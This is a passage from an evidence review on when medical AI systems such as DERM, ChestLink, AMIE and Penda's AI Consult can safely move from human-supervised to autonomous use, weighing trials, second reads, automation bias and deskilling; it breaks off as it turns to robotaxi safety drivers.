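Later research suggests that the convenience of AI screening matters. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous AI screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye examination to 100%. A test that misses one case in eight can still find more disease than a specialist if half the patients never see the specialist. But screening protects patients' sight only if those it flags then get treatment.

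According to the same paper, such systems make screening faster and easier to access but lose continual feedback. During the trial, experts graded everyone's eyes, including those the AI had cleared, but nobody does this in a clinic. If a new camera or a different group of patients made the AI less accurate, the clinic might not know until patients the AI had cleared turned up elsewhere with damaged eyes.

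The company ran a new study for a major change to the product. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* tested a successor, LumineticsGo, at eight US primary care sites in 2023. LumineticsGo uses a cheaper handheld camera and takes one picture of each eye instead of two. The company funded this study too, but the researchers registered the outcomes publicly and took advice from the FDA on the design.

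### Skin lesions and the second read

In England, GPs refer more than 650,000 people a year to the National Health Service (NHS) urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer, and only about 6% turn out to have it. Appointments for the rest lengthen the wait for patients with painful conditions such as psoriasis. An AI that could safely discharge some of the people without cancer would give specialists more time for other patients.

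DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions from photographs that a healthcare assistant or clinical photographer takes with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. It gives each lesion one of seven labels, from melanoma to benign. DERM labels a lesion melanoma if it has enough features of melanoma to cross a fixed threshold, even if the lesion is probably harmless. A patient is eligible for discharge only if all their lesions are labelled benign. Everyone else goes to a hospital dermatologist.

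Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, reported on 14,500 patients at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. Several of them worked for Skin Analytics. Whenever DERM, the company's AI, proposed a discharge, a consultant dermatologist working with the company reviewed the photographs and history within 48 hours, a step called the second read. The company replaced version A of DERM with version B in April 2022.

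| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Discharges DERM proposed | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Discharges the second reader overturned | 583 (37%) | 734 (41%) |
| Skin cancers found among the overturned cases | 12 | 0 |

Reviewers accepted only about 60% of DERM's discharges, far below the 95% agreement that Utah requires for acne creams. But most of these disagreements seem to have come from the reviewers' caution. Second readers held back 734 patients whom version B would have discharged. Hospital dermatologists immediately discharged 270 of them, and nobody found a cancer in the rest. Judging the AI only on agreement would have meant counting all 734 as possible errors.

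The second read caught 12 cancers among the cases version A had marked for discharge, about one in every 130. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the overall results provided "sufficient evidence to support the removal of the second-read for low-risk lesions". They suggested that other makers should first meet their sensitivity targets for at least six months at two or more sites.

Version B cleared many more harmless lesions than version A, but it also labeled as benign about 12% of the lesions that should have gone to a dermatologist, up from 6%. The table leaves out these errors. The lesions version B mislabeled were atypical moles and precancerous growths, not cancers, but some of these become cancer if untreated.

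### What the critics thought was missing

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) disputed the conclusion in their *Commentary* on the paper. They pointed out that DERM had not assessed 24.7% of the patients and that the paper did not break down the reasons. If the difficult lesions were among those left out, the results would overstate how well DERM performs.

Anderson and colleagues' most serious objection concerns version B's clean record. In Birmingham, 15.9% of referred patients had a recorded skin cancer under version A, compared with 8.0% under version B. In West Suffolk the share fell from 15.5% to 9.7%. Since a new algorithm can't reduce the number of people who have cancer, they suspect that many of the later patients were still waiting for a biopsy when the company counted, so their cancers had not been recorded. They also noted that the specificity figures for benign lesions left out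 atypical moles, which are among the hardest to tell from melanoma. In Birmingham, version B classified only 40% of those moles as non-malignant.

*Response*, the original team's reply, accepts part of the point about missing outcomes but denies that it substantially undermines the results. It cites a newer company report covering about 30,000 lesions with a final diagnosis at 11 NHS deployments, in which DERM still met its targets. That makes a large hidden failure less likely. But the report is still the company's own count, and it does not give the full account of every excluded patient that Anderson and colleagues had asked for.

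Under version B, the AI and the second reader agreed to discharge 1,049 patients. Even complete biopsy results would not show whether any of these patients had cancer, because hospitals do not biopsy a lesion that everyone thinks harmless. Thomas and colleagues looked for patients who came back with cancer in the same lesion and found none. This is reassuring about fast-growing cancers, but less so about slow ones or about patients who went to another hospital.

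### NICE changes its mind

The law stopped requiring the second read in June 2022, when DERM received a British class IIa certificate. Hospitals could then discharge patients based on the AI's assessment alone, though the health service still had to decide whether it wanted them to. DERM now also has a European class III certificate, the class for the highest-risk devices.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on treatments and devices. Its draft guidance of August 2024, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, said that DERM needed more research before the NHS could use it. The company's data at the time suggested a sensitivity of 95% for melanoma, and NICE's committee calculated that DERM could wrongly discharge 1 in 20 people with the disease.

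That may overstate the danger. Thomas and colleagues counted a melanoma as missed if DERM gave it any other label, even that of another cancer, in which case the patient still saw a dermatologist. If the company calculated its later figure in the same way, fewer than 1 in 20 melanoma patients would have been sent home. Supporters, on the other hand, tend to quote a figure that sounds too good. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust says in *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* that DERM rules out melanoma with 99.96% accuracy. That figure presumably counts everyone the AI clears, nearly all of whom never had melanoma, so it would be high even for a mediocre test.

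The final guidance, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. After objections to the draft, a panel found that the committee had not followed NICE's rules for early assessments and would have recommended the AI if it had. The change from the draft was not based on new accuracy data.

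The comparative evidence was mixed. In one study, DERM detected 94.0% of cancers, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists reading photographs. In another, DERM detected 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists seeing patients in person, but it cleared only 45.0% of the lesions that were not cancer, compared with their 77.4%. Neither study tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equivalent. NICE's external assessors estimated that adding a professional's review could raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%. Among 1,000 people with cancer, the review would then catch about 30 whom the AI alone would miss.

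Clinical experts on the committee worried less about patients with cancer than about those without it. DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion, so it often can't identify the condition of a patient who is cleared to leave the urgent queue. She may still need an ordinary appointment, in which case DERM has only moved her to a slower queue. The British Association of Dermatologists has a similar concern about diagnostic AI generally, which it thinks could improve care but should not add to existing pressures or inequalities.

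NICE attached several conditions. The company must confirm every year that it is collecting the evidence, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if it isn't. Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy. A professional must also review the lesions of patients with black or brown skin, because cancer is so rare in these groups that there is little data. Thomas and colleagues' study included 94 such lesions with a final diagnosis, of which one was a basal cell carcinoma. DERM referred it correctly, but one case is too few to estimate a miss rate.

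NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged, but it revised the accompanying plan. For its next decision, it no longer considers it essential to have evidence comparing DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists reading photographs. This seems a mistake, since that comparison is close to what Anderson and colleagues were asking about. However, NICE also requests separate data on DERM with and without a professional's review. Those data should help to show how much the review adds, provided that somebody follows up the patients whom DERM discharges without it.

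### How a hospital drops the second read

Each hospital makes the final decision on autonomous use. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises new sites to consider starting with a second read and says they can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence". NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests keeping the second read for "an agreed number of interactions". Neither document specifies the number, the pass mark or a result that would bring the second read back. Hospitals could set these themselves, but those with long waiting lists have a strong incentive to move to autonomous use early.

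Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London began using DERM in 2022. During the pilot, a dermatologist from Skin Analytics, the company behind DERM, reviewed every benign case. A case study by the company reported that the pathway discharged 21% of the first 4,000 patients this way, and that the share could reach 38% without the review. The company planned to remove the review after the pilot if DERM performed well enough, and the hospital now discharges patients with benign lesions on DERM's decision. In *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital leads the way with autonomous AI technology*, the hospital's NHS trust says it expects this to free more than 30% of urgent skin cancer appointments. In 2025 the trust extended autonomous use to West Middlesex, its other hospital.

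Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI* reports a smaller gain. With DERM working alone, the AI discharged 36% of patients and the trust's dermatologists another 18%, for a total of 54%. With a second read, the total was 49%. Dropping the second read therefore added 5 percentage points and saved the second readers' time. According to NICE, a second read costs £17 per case on top of the basic £30. An evaluation published by NIHR ARC KSS, a research network in south-east England, estimated that in hospitals DERM returned £1.70 for every £1 spent, and that this could rise to £2.00 without the second read. In GP practices, it estimated that removing the second read would lower the return from £1.10 to £1.00.

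Pressure to expand is likely to grow. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* quotes the government's ten-year health plan as saying that AI triage will become standard practice "subject to NICE approval". NICE's three-year period runs until 2028, and by then many hospitals may have organised their clinics around the AI.

### Chest X-rays, one hospital at a time

ChestLink has the narrowest job of the three. It identifies normal chest X-rays and writes their reports, leaving every X-ray that might be abnormal to a radiologist. Its maker, the Lithuanian company Oxipit, also sells ChestEye, which has the harder task of looking for 75 conditions and reporting what it finds.

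Oxipit introduces its X-ray AI in three stages at each hospital. The AI first reads X-rays from the hospital's archive, and staff compare its answers with the radiologists' original reports. This audit shows how many X-rays the AI could have handled without a radiologist and how often it would have called an abnormal one normal. In the second stage, the AI reads new X-rays, and people check the reports in which it calls an X-ray normal. The AI issues those reports by itself only in the last stage.

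The audit can compare an X-ray from two years ago with the patient's later medical history, which reviewers of new cases don't have. If the radiologist and the AI both missed a small tumour, the hospital can still find the mistake by rechecking the earlier X-rays of patients who were later diagnosed with lung cancer. The supervised stage then tests things the archive can't, such as whether a new X-ray machine or the hospital's software causes problems. Repeating the process at each site follows Bergman's advice on local validation.

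Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on this kind of AI in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. In studies that set the threshold for unsupervised reporting, sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was above 99%, but specificity was only 28% to 67%. To miss so few abnormal X-rays, the AI has to send many normal ones to a radiologist too. A made-up hospital with 10,000 X-rays, half of them abnormal, and an AI with a sensitivity of exactly 99% illustrates the effect.

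| | Specificity 28% | Specificity 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays reported correctly by the AI | 1,400 | 3,350 |
| Abnormal X-rays reported as normal | 50 | 50 |
| Share of the AI's normal reports that are wrong | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Share of all X-rays the radiologists no longer read | 14.5% | 34% |

The same 99% sensitivity can therefore bring very different benefits. A hospital at the cautious end would accept 50 errors to save a seventh of its radiologists' reading. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how serious the errors are, since missing a small tumour matters far more than missing an old healed rib fracture. It also depends on how many such errors radiologists make. Nash and colleagues propose that an autonomous AI should do at least as well as the existing professional standard.

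They also found no agreed meaning of "normal". Some studies count any chronic change as abnormal, while others allow minor findings under the heading "unremarkable". Lungs that look normal for an 80-year-old may be alarming in a student. A looser definition lets the AI report more X-rays on its own and changes what counts as an error. A hospital therefore can't compare two products until it knows which definition each maker used.

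ChestLink was the first AI to receive a European certificate, in class IIb, for reporting chest X-rays without a radiologist. The certificate covers only X-rays with no abnormality. In the United Kingdom, however, reporting X-rays without a human is illegal. Nash and colleagues explain that the regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report. DERM may discharge patients there because a photograph of a mole involves no radiation, so the difference in the rules has little to do with which system's errors are worse.

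### Certainty about the picture and about the patient

All three products work without a doctor only on the cases that should be easiest, though their limits differ. IDx-DR answers a single question about a defined group of patients and rejects poor-quality images. DERM labels each lesion with the most serious plausible diagnosis, and about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for it, including those under nails or on palms and soles. ChestLink handles on its own only the X-rays that look clearly normal.

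| System | What it may decide alone | How missed disease could come to light before graduation | And afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Whether an adult with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy | Experts graded every participant, including those the AI had cleared | At a later eye examination |
| DERM | Whether a patient whose lesions all look benign can leave the urgent pathway | The second reader objected and a biopsy found cancer | If the patient returns or a cancer register shows a later diagnosis |
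| ChestLink | Whether a chest X-ray is normal | Radiologists' reports and later diagnoses in the archive, then checks on new X-rays | If radiologists reread a sample, or the patient falls ill |

This is a sensible way to move an AI to unsupervised work, because a hospital can start with a strict threshold and relax it as the AI's track record grows. But the AI's certainty is based on the image, which may leave out important information. Version A of DERM labelled as benign two melanomas that lay beneath the skin and had not changed its surface. A panel later decided that these lesions had been unsuitable for the AI. Excluding them therefore depended on a photographer or healthcare assistant recognising them, and no threshold in the software could have helped.

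Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a more detailed scan even if his X-ray is normal. A radiologist who read the request might recommend one, but an AI given only the image would not. In the retinopathy trial, IDx-DR did not flag 6 people with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. It was not designed to, but a patient who thinks she has had her eyes tested may skip the examination that would have found the problem.

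Once the AI works unsupervised, someone has to look for missed cases on purpose. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. If 1.5% of those reports were wrong, as in the made-up hospital, 200 rereadings would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error. For DERM, rereading photographs would not find a melanoma that the photographs don't show. The national cancer register might reveal it, because it records diagnoses at any hospital, and NICE names the register as a possible source of data. Linking it to the list of patients whom DERM discharged would cost much less than a second read of every case.

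The rereading would also help prevent the loss of skills that Bressman warned about. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only the abnormal and doubtful X-rays will tire faster and lose their sense of what normal looks like. They propose mixing some of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal back into the radiologists' lists. If the radiologists don't know which ones these are, the same readings can test the AI and keep the radiologists in practice.

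## Doctors checking AI and AI checking doctors

A radiologist can check an AI's reading of an X-ray by looking at the same X-ray. In a consultation, the AI also has to gather the information, and a reviewer who reads its notes may not realise that it failed to ask something. Google has tried two ways of supervising an AI that interviews patients. A physician either reviews its work after the conversation or watches the conversation live.

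### A history without a diagnosis

Google's AI, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), interviews patients by text. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a guarded version, which may question a patient but may not tell her what she probably has or what to do about it. It works in five steps:

1. AMIE asks about her symptoms, medicines, past illnesses and family until it can list some possible diagnoses.
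2. It asks further questions to decide between them, without telling her what they are.
3. It summarises what she has said, lets her correct it, and explains that a physician will see the conversation.
4. It writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to her.
5. A primary care physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits the note or message if necessary, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

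A separate component checks each of AMIE's replies before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice. When one patient asked whether her problem could be cancer, AMIE acknowledged her worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities. AMIE therefore takes the history unsupervised, and only its advice is reviewed beforehand.

Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement on 60 scripted cases. An actor played each case three times, once to AMIE, once to an early-career primary care physician, and once to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them, and another group of physicians judged the results.

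| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (automated rating) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Judges rated the final result favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

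AMIE also asked about 64% of the warning signs listed in the scripts, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. But it sometimes got facts wrong. In one case it overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The human groups misremembered details at least as often.

The comparison probably understates the clinicians' ability. None of them had trained for consultations by text, and the rule against giving advice suited the software better because physicians usually discuss possible diagnoses during a consultation.

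The reviewers' own performance matters more for graduation. They accepted 93.3% of AMIE's messages, but the judges approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of AMIE's cases. When the judges disapproved, it was mostly because they thought the reviewer had edited the note badly. In 55% of cases, the reviewers saw no clinically important reason to change AMIE's message. One could therefore report an agreement rate of 93% or 55% from the same reviews, depending on whether edited messages count as agreement.

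In one simulation, physicians who signed off on AMIE's notes didn't always make them better. Their edits improved the diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The same reviewers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 cases. They may have had less to correct in AMIE's work. They also often cut AMIE's long explanations, and some edited with billing or later care in mind, which the judges may not have valued. The edits made no clear difference to the readability or accuracy of the notes.

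### A hundred patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a less restricted version of AMIE on real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did suggest possible diagnoses, which it described as topics to raise with the doctor. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

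A supervising physician watched every conversation through a shared screen. The physician had to step in if someone might be harmed, if the AI upset the patient, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The team first tried the system on ten patients, then paused recruiting while staff read all the transcripts.

Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. By the rule of three, this rules out a true rate of stops above about 3%. But halfway through, the team switched to a faster underlying model because the system had become slow. If the two models have to be judged separately, the 50 conversations for each rule out only rates above about 6%.

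The count also omits three smaller interventions. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. A third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. None of these met the criteria for a stop, but nobody would have made them if the AI had been unsupervised. A scheme that uses such a record to decide whether an AI can work unsupervised should count everything the supervisor adds, including what they say after the conversation.

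The study also excluded many of the hardest cases. Clinic staff had already removed patients who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Two such patients got through because the reason they had given for the appointment was not what they wanted to discuss. Nobody in the study needed to go to an emergency department, so the study did not test whether AMIE would send a patient who did.

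Of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 88 and put it first for 55. Physicians who compared plans without knowing their source found no significant difference in safety or in the quality of the diagnoses, but they found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had more information to work from, since they could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, whereas AMIE had only the chat.

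AMIE became more confident as its conversations went on, but its confidence didn't predict whether it was right. Brodeur and colleagues point out that doctors' confidence is a poor guide too. An AI like this could not safely use its own confidence to decide which cases to hand over. Fixed triggers, such as chest pain or pregnancy, would be safer.

### An AI that reads the doctor's notes

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check its clinicians' work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the clinicians' notes during the visit. Whenever a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool returns one of three colours. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice that the clinician may open or ignore.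 Red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but does not have to follow.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Its authors came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI funded the work. Penda gave about half of its clinicians, chosen at random, access to the AI tool and ran it in shadow mode for the others. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI.

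The table covers the main study period. The error rates are approximate, worked out from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

The AI prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14, which would be about 29,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. But the panel judged that about half of all visits still contained a treatment error. Even when the AI's final colour for treatment was green, the panel found an error in a third of visits, so a green mark doesn't justify skipping further checks.

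The panel's judgements are uncertain too. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. They also saw only the notes, and clinicians with the AI wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement in history-taking may have come from writing down questions that other clinicians asked but didn't record. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this problem in Nigeria by having physicians at the clinics examine and treat the same patients before judging the health workers' plans. They also used laboratory tests to check for common conditions.

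Access to the tool wasn't enough to change what Penda's clinicians did. In the first month, 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. The estimated reduction in treatment errors that month was only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the AI and stayed at about 40% among the others.

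Clinicians also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with access to the AI and hardly changed in the group without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians were learning. The clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved did not improve, and by the end they were ignoring more warnings than before.

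Patients' health was harder to assess. Only about 39% of patients answered a call about eight days after the visit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Patients' opinions can also mislead. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, presumably because they got the medicine they wanted.

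Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One was about a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The AI had produced several red warnings, but the clinician was in the group that couldn't see them. The other was about an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had access to the AI. The AI recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warning, because the display was unreliable in the first weeks. The AI's advice had not created a new danger in any of the reported cases.

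### The randomised trial

A study designed mainly to measure patients' health followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

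Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. These results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions.

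As in the first study, experts rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red warnings and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully and 57% in part. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28% of cases.

Penda's campaign may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since the trial offered clinicians no extra incentive to use the tool. The clinics also already had good quality control, and most patients with minor infections recover whatever the clinician does.

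The experts judged 42 of the 1,000 warnings to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician can ignore a bad warning, but if the AI changed prescriptions itself, a similar error rate would mean dozens of unsafe or inappropriate changes in every thousand. An AI that has proved useful as a checker still needs separate validation before it acts on its own.

### When correction makes things worse

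In the Kenyan trial, clinicians often failed to use good advice. From evidence of this kind, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues conclude in a JAMA viewpoint that supervision itself may become harmful. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes their reasoning. They argue that AI already outperforms physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases, and that once an AI is consistently better at a task, a physician who can overrule it will replace more right answers than wrong ones. They expect AI to be ready to do some clinical work alone by 2030, a prospect they find "unsettling", according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

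The reasoning is sound within its limits. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and a doctor overrules it in 100. If 30 of those decisions correct a mistake and 70 replace a right answer with a wrong one, the doctor has caught most of the AI's mistakes but raised the total number of errors from 50 to 90.

Emanuel and colleagues' main evidence is an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved the results where people alone did better than the AI, but made them worse where the AI alone did better. They also cite a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. This second finding is weaker, because a reviewer who adds nothing does no harm beyond wasting time.

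The premise that AI is already better rests mostly on simulations. In one, physicians judged AMIE's questions about the main complaint favourably in 97% of cases, and human doctors' in 50%. But as Brodeur and colleagues note, those doctors had to work by text, which they don't normally do. In the Boston clinic, where doctors saw patients in the usual way, AMIE had no such lead. In another study, Microsoft's AI was right about four times as often as a group of physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone can beat people who have the same AI to help them, but notes that such studies don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

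The best support comes from a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients under ordinary care. The AI had only one drug to adjust and regular measurements to guide it, so its task was narrow, like the imaging tasks that AI already performs alone.

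Two of the four authors have a financial interest in Curai Health, and one of them, Vinod Khosla, has also invested in OpenAI. These interests don't refute the argument, but they give readers some reason to want the central claim tested by people who would not profit from it. Emanuel and colleagues do acknowledge that most of the evidence is simulated, that AI can behave unpredictably under attack, and that some recent studies still favour physicians, including in cases with atypical features.

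In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that decades of work on improving health care give reason for caution. He refers to a standard scheme for assessing care by its structure (such as staff and equipment), processes and outcomes. The distinction matters in the Kenyan trial, where the AI improved the recorded diagnoses and plans without a clear effect on patients' health. Beating physicians at diagnosis in an examination is even weaker evidence that an AI improves outcomes.

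### Reviewers who trust too much or too little

A human check can fail in two opposite ways, one of which is automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays to classify, along with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

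The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Emanuel and colleagues report that about three-quarters of studies on the subject found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Both failures can occur in one clinic. A tired doctor may approve a long list of routine decisions without much thought, then overrule the AI on the one case they feel strongly about.

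Nicholson Price, a law professor who studies medical AI, argues that most clinicians lack the time or the expertise to supervise it. The Boston study offers some evidence that time is short. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. Live supervision wouldn't solve this at scale, because it occupies a physician for the whole conversation. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers responded badly to most red warnings, even though the warnings were usually right. Some may have been too busy, but others probably lacked the expertise to tell whether the AI was right.

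Long use of AI may also erode the skills that supervisors need. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

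If the AI caused the whole drop, doctors working without it would miss an adenoma in 6 more patients out of every 100. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed. It also doesn't show that doctors did worse while using the AI. The danger is in cases where the AI is unavailable or somebody needs to check it.

The Kenyan clinicians seemed to improve over a similar period, possibly because they committed to a diagnosis or prescription before the AI criticized it. An AI that marks a growth on the screen, by contrast, does part of the looking for the doctor. But Korom and colleagues measured the clinicians while they still had the AI. Researchers would have to take the tool away for a few weeks and check the clinicians' work to know whether the skill lasts.

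### The case for a teammate

The analysis of 106 experiments also supports keeping people involved wherever they are still better than the AI. That may well include cases where the doctor knows something the AI does not, such as from pressing on a painful abdomen or noticing that a patient is frightened of her husband. In the Boston study, doctors who read AMIE's work found it helpful in 75% of cases, and 57% thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. Several said they spent less of the visit collecting facts and more checking them and advising the patient.

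AI can also catch what people miss. A Kenyan clinician told WNYC, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, about a child she would have sent home "on any other day". AI Consult prompted her to look again, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A trial of nearly 10,000 patients failed to confirm a benefit, and one story can't establish it. If there is a benefit, it would look like this case, a rare and serious one among thousands in which the second opinion makes no difference.

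How much a second opinion helps depends on what happens when the doctor and the AI disagree. If the doctor always has the final say, the result can be worse than the AI alone, as in the example of the 100 overruled cases. A safer rule lets either party add caution but not remove it. The second read of DERM's discharges followed this rule. Dermatologists could keep a patient on the urgent pathway but didn't discharge anyone whom the AI had referred. Most of their objections proved unnecessary and usually led to an extra appointment, but a correct objection may have saved a life.

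This rule works because an extra appointment is usually a safe default. It works less well for treatment, where doing nothing can also kill. If an AI recommends oxygen for an infant and the clinician disagrees, neither choice is obviously the cautious one, so the clinic needs a quick third opinion. At Penda, a clinician can acknowledge a red warning and carry on without consulting anyone else. A clinic could instead send the most dangerous unresolved warnings to a senior colleague. This would take time, so it would be practical only if such warnings were rare and usually right.

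### Agreement and the better AI

An agreement rate is a poor measure of an AI that may be better than its reviewer, because it counts every disagreement against the AI. Suppose a physician is right in 85% of cases and the AI in 95%. They will agree in at most 90% of cases, even if the AI makes only mistakes that the physician also makes. This AI would fail the 95% threshold in Utah's acne pilot, while an AI that gave the physician's answer every time, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

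Passive review inflates the AI's score. A physician who only has to click to approve may do so because they checked the case and agreed, because they trusted the AI, or because they were in a hurry. Having physicians decide a smaller number of cases before seeing the AI's answer would be much more informative, especially if someone else judged the disagreements without knowing which answer was the AI's.

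Before removing the reviewer, a service should also find out what the reviewer contributes. Vedadi and colleagues could do this because they kept AMIE's notes from before and after physicians edited them. Any service with prior review could keep the same record. If physicians' changes mostly improve the AI's decisions, the AI isn't ready to work alone. If the changes mostly make its decisions worse, that is a much stronger reason to let it work alone than a high agreement rate. If physicians change almost nothing, the record shows little until someone tests whether they catch planted errors.

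Returning an AI to supervised work also requires enough reviewers. Suppose an AI conducts 1,000 consultations a week alone and a fault forces it back to prior review. Reviewing AMIE's work took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, the clinic would need enough physician time for about 600 consultations a week. If it had reduced its staff after the AI began working unsupervised, it would have to close the service or let people approve cases without reading them properly.

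The physicians would also have to be skilled enough to serve as backup. A clinic could reserve a share of ordinary cases for them to handle without the AI and track their results, much as the Polish study did for colonoscopy. If their results fell, the clinic would learn that their skills were weakening before it had to rely on them. The clinic would lose some of the savings from unsupervised work. The reserved patients might also get somewhat worse care if the AI is better, so the clinic should keep the share small and choose cases in which a mistake can be corrected.

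## Robotaxis and the removal of the safety driver

A physician can read an AI's prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, but nobody can approve every turn of a steering wheel in advance. A supervised self-driving car therefore has a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the road and takes over if the software makes a mistake. Graduation to unsupervised operation means taking that person out of the car. Several companies have done this with robotaxis, self-driving cars that carry paying passengers. The decision also affects pedestrians and other drivers, who did not choose to take part.

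### California's three permits

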